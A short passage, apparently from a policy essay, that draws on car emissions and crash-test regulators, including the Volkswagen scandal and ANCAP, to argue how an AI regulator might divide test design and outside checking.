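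The European emissions test had an expert committee, but for years regulators did not act on the gap between test results and fuel use on the road, which anyone could estimate from drivers' fuel records. Outsiders kept publishing that gap, and an ICCT analysis led to the exposure of the Volkswagen scandal. Regulators can be slow to admit that a test they have invested in no longer works, so even a regulator with good test designers should pay for outside checks and publish the results.

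All four regulators have, or can call on, people who understand how to design their tests, and none simply adopted a finished one. ANCAP comes closest to doing so, but it helps write the protocols. The car programmes leave much of the physical testing to laboratories but keep control of the protocol. An AI regulator could practically divide the work the same way.
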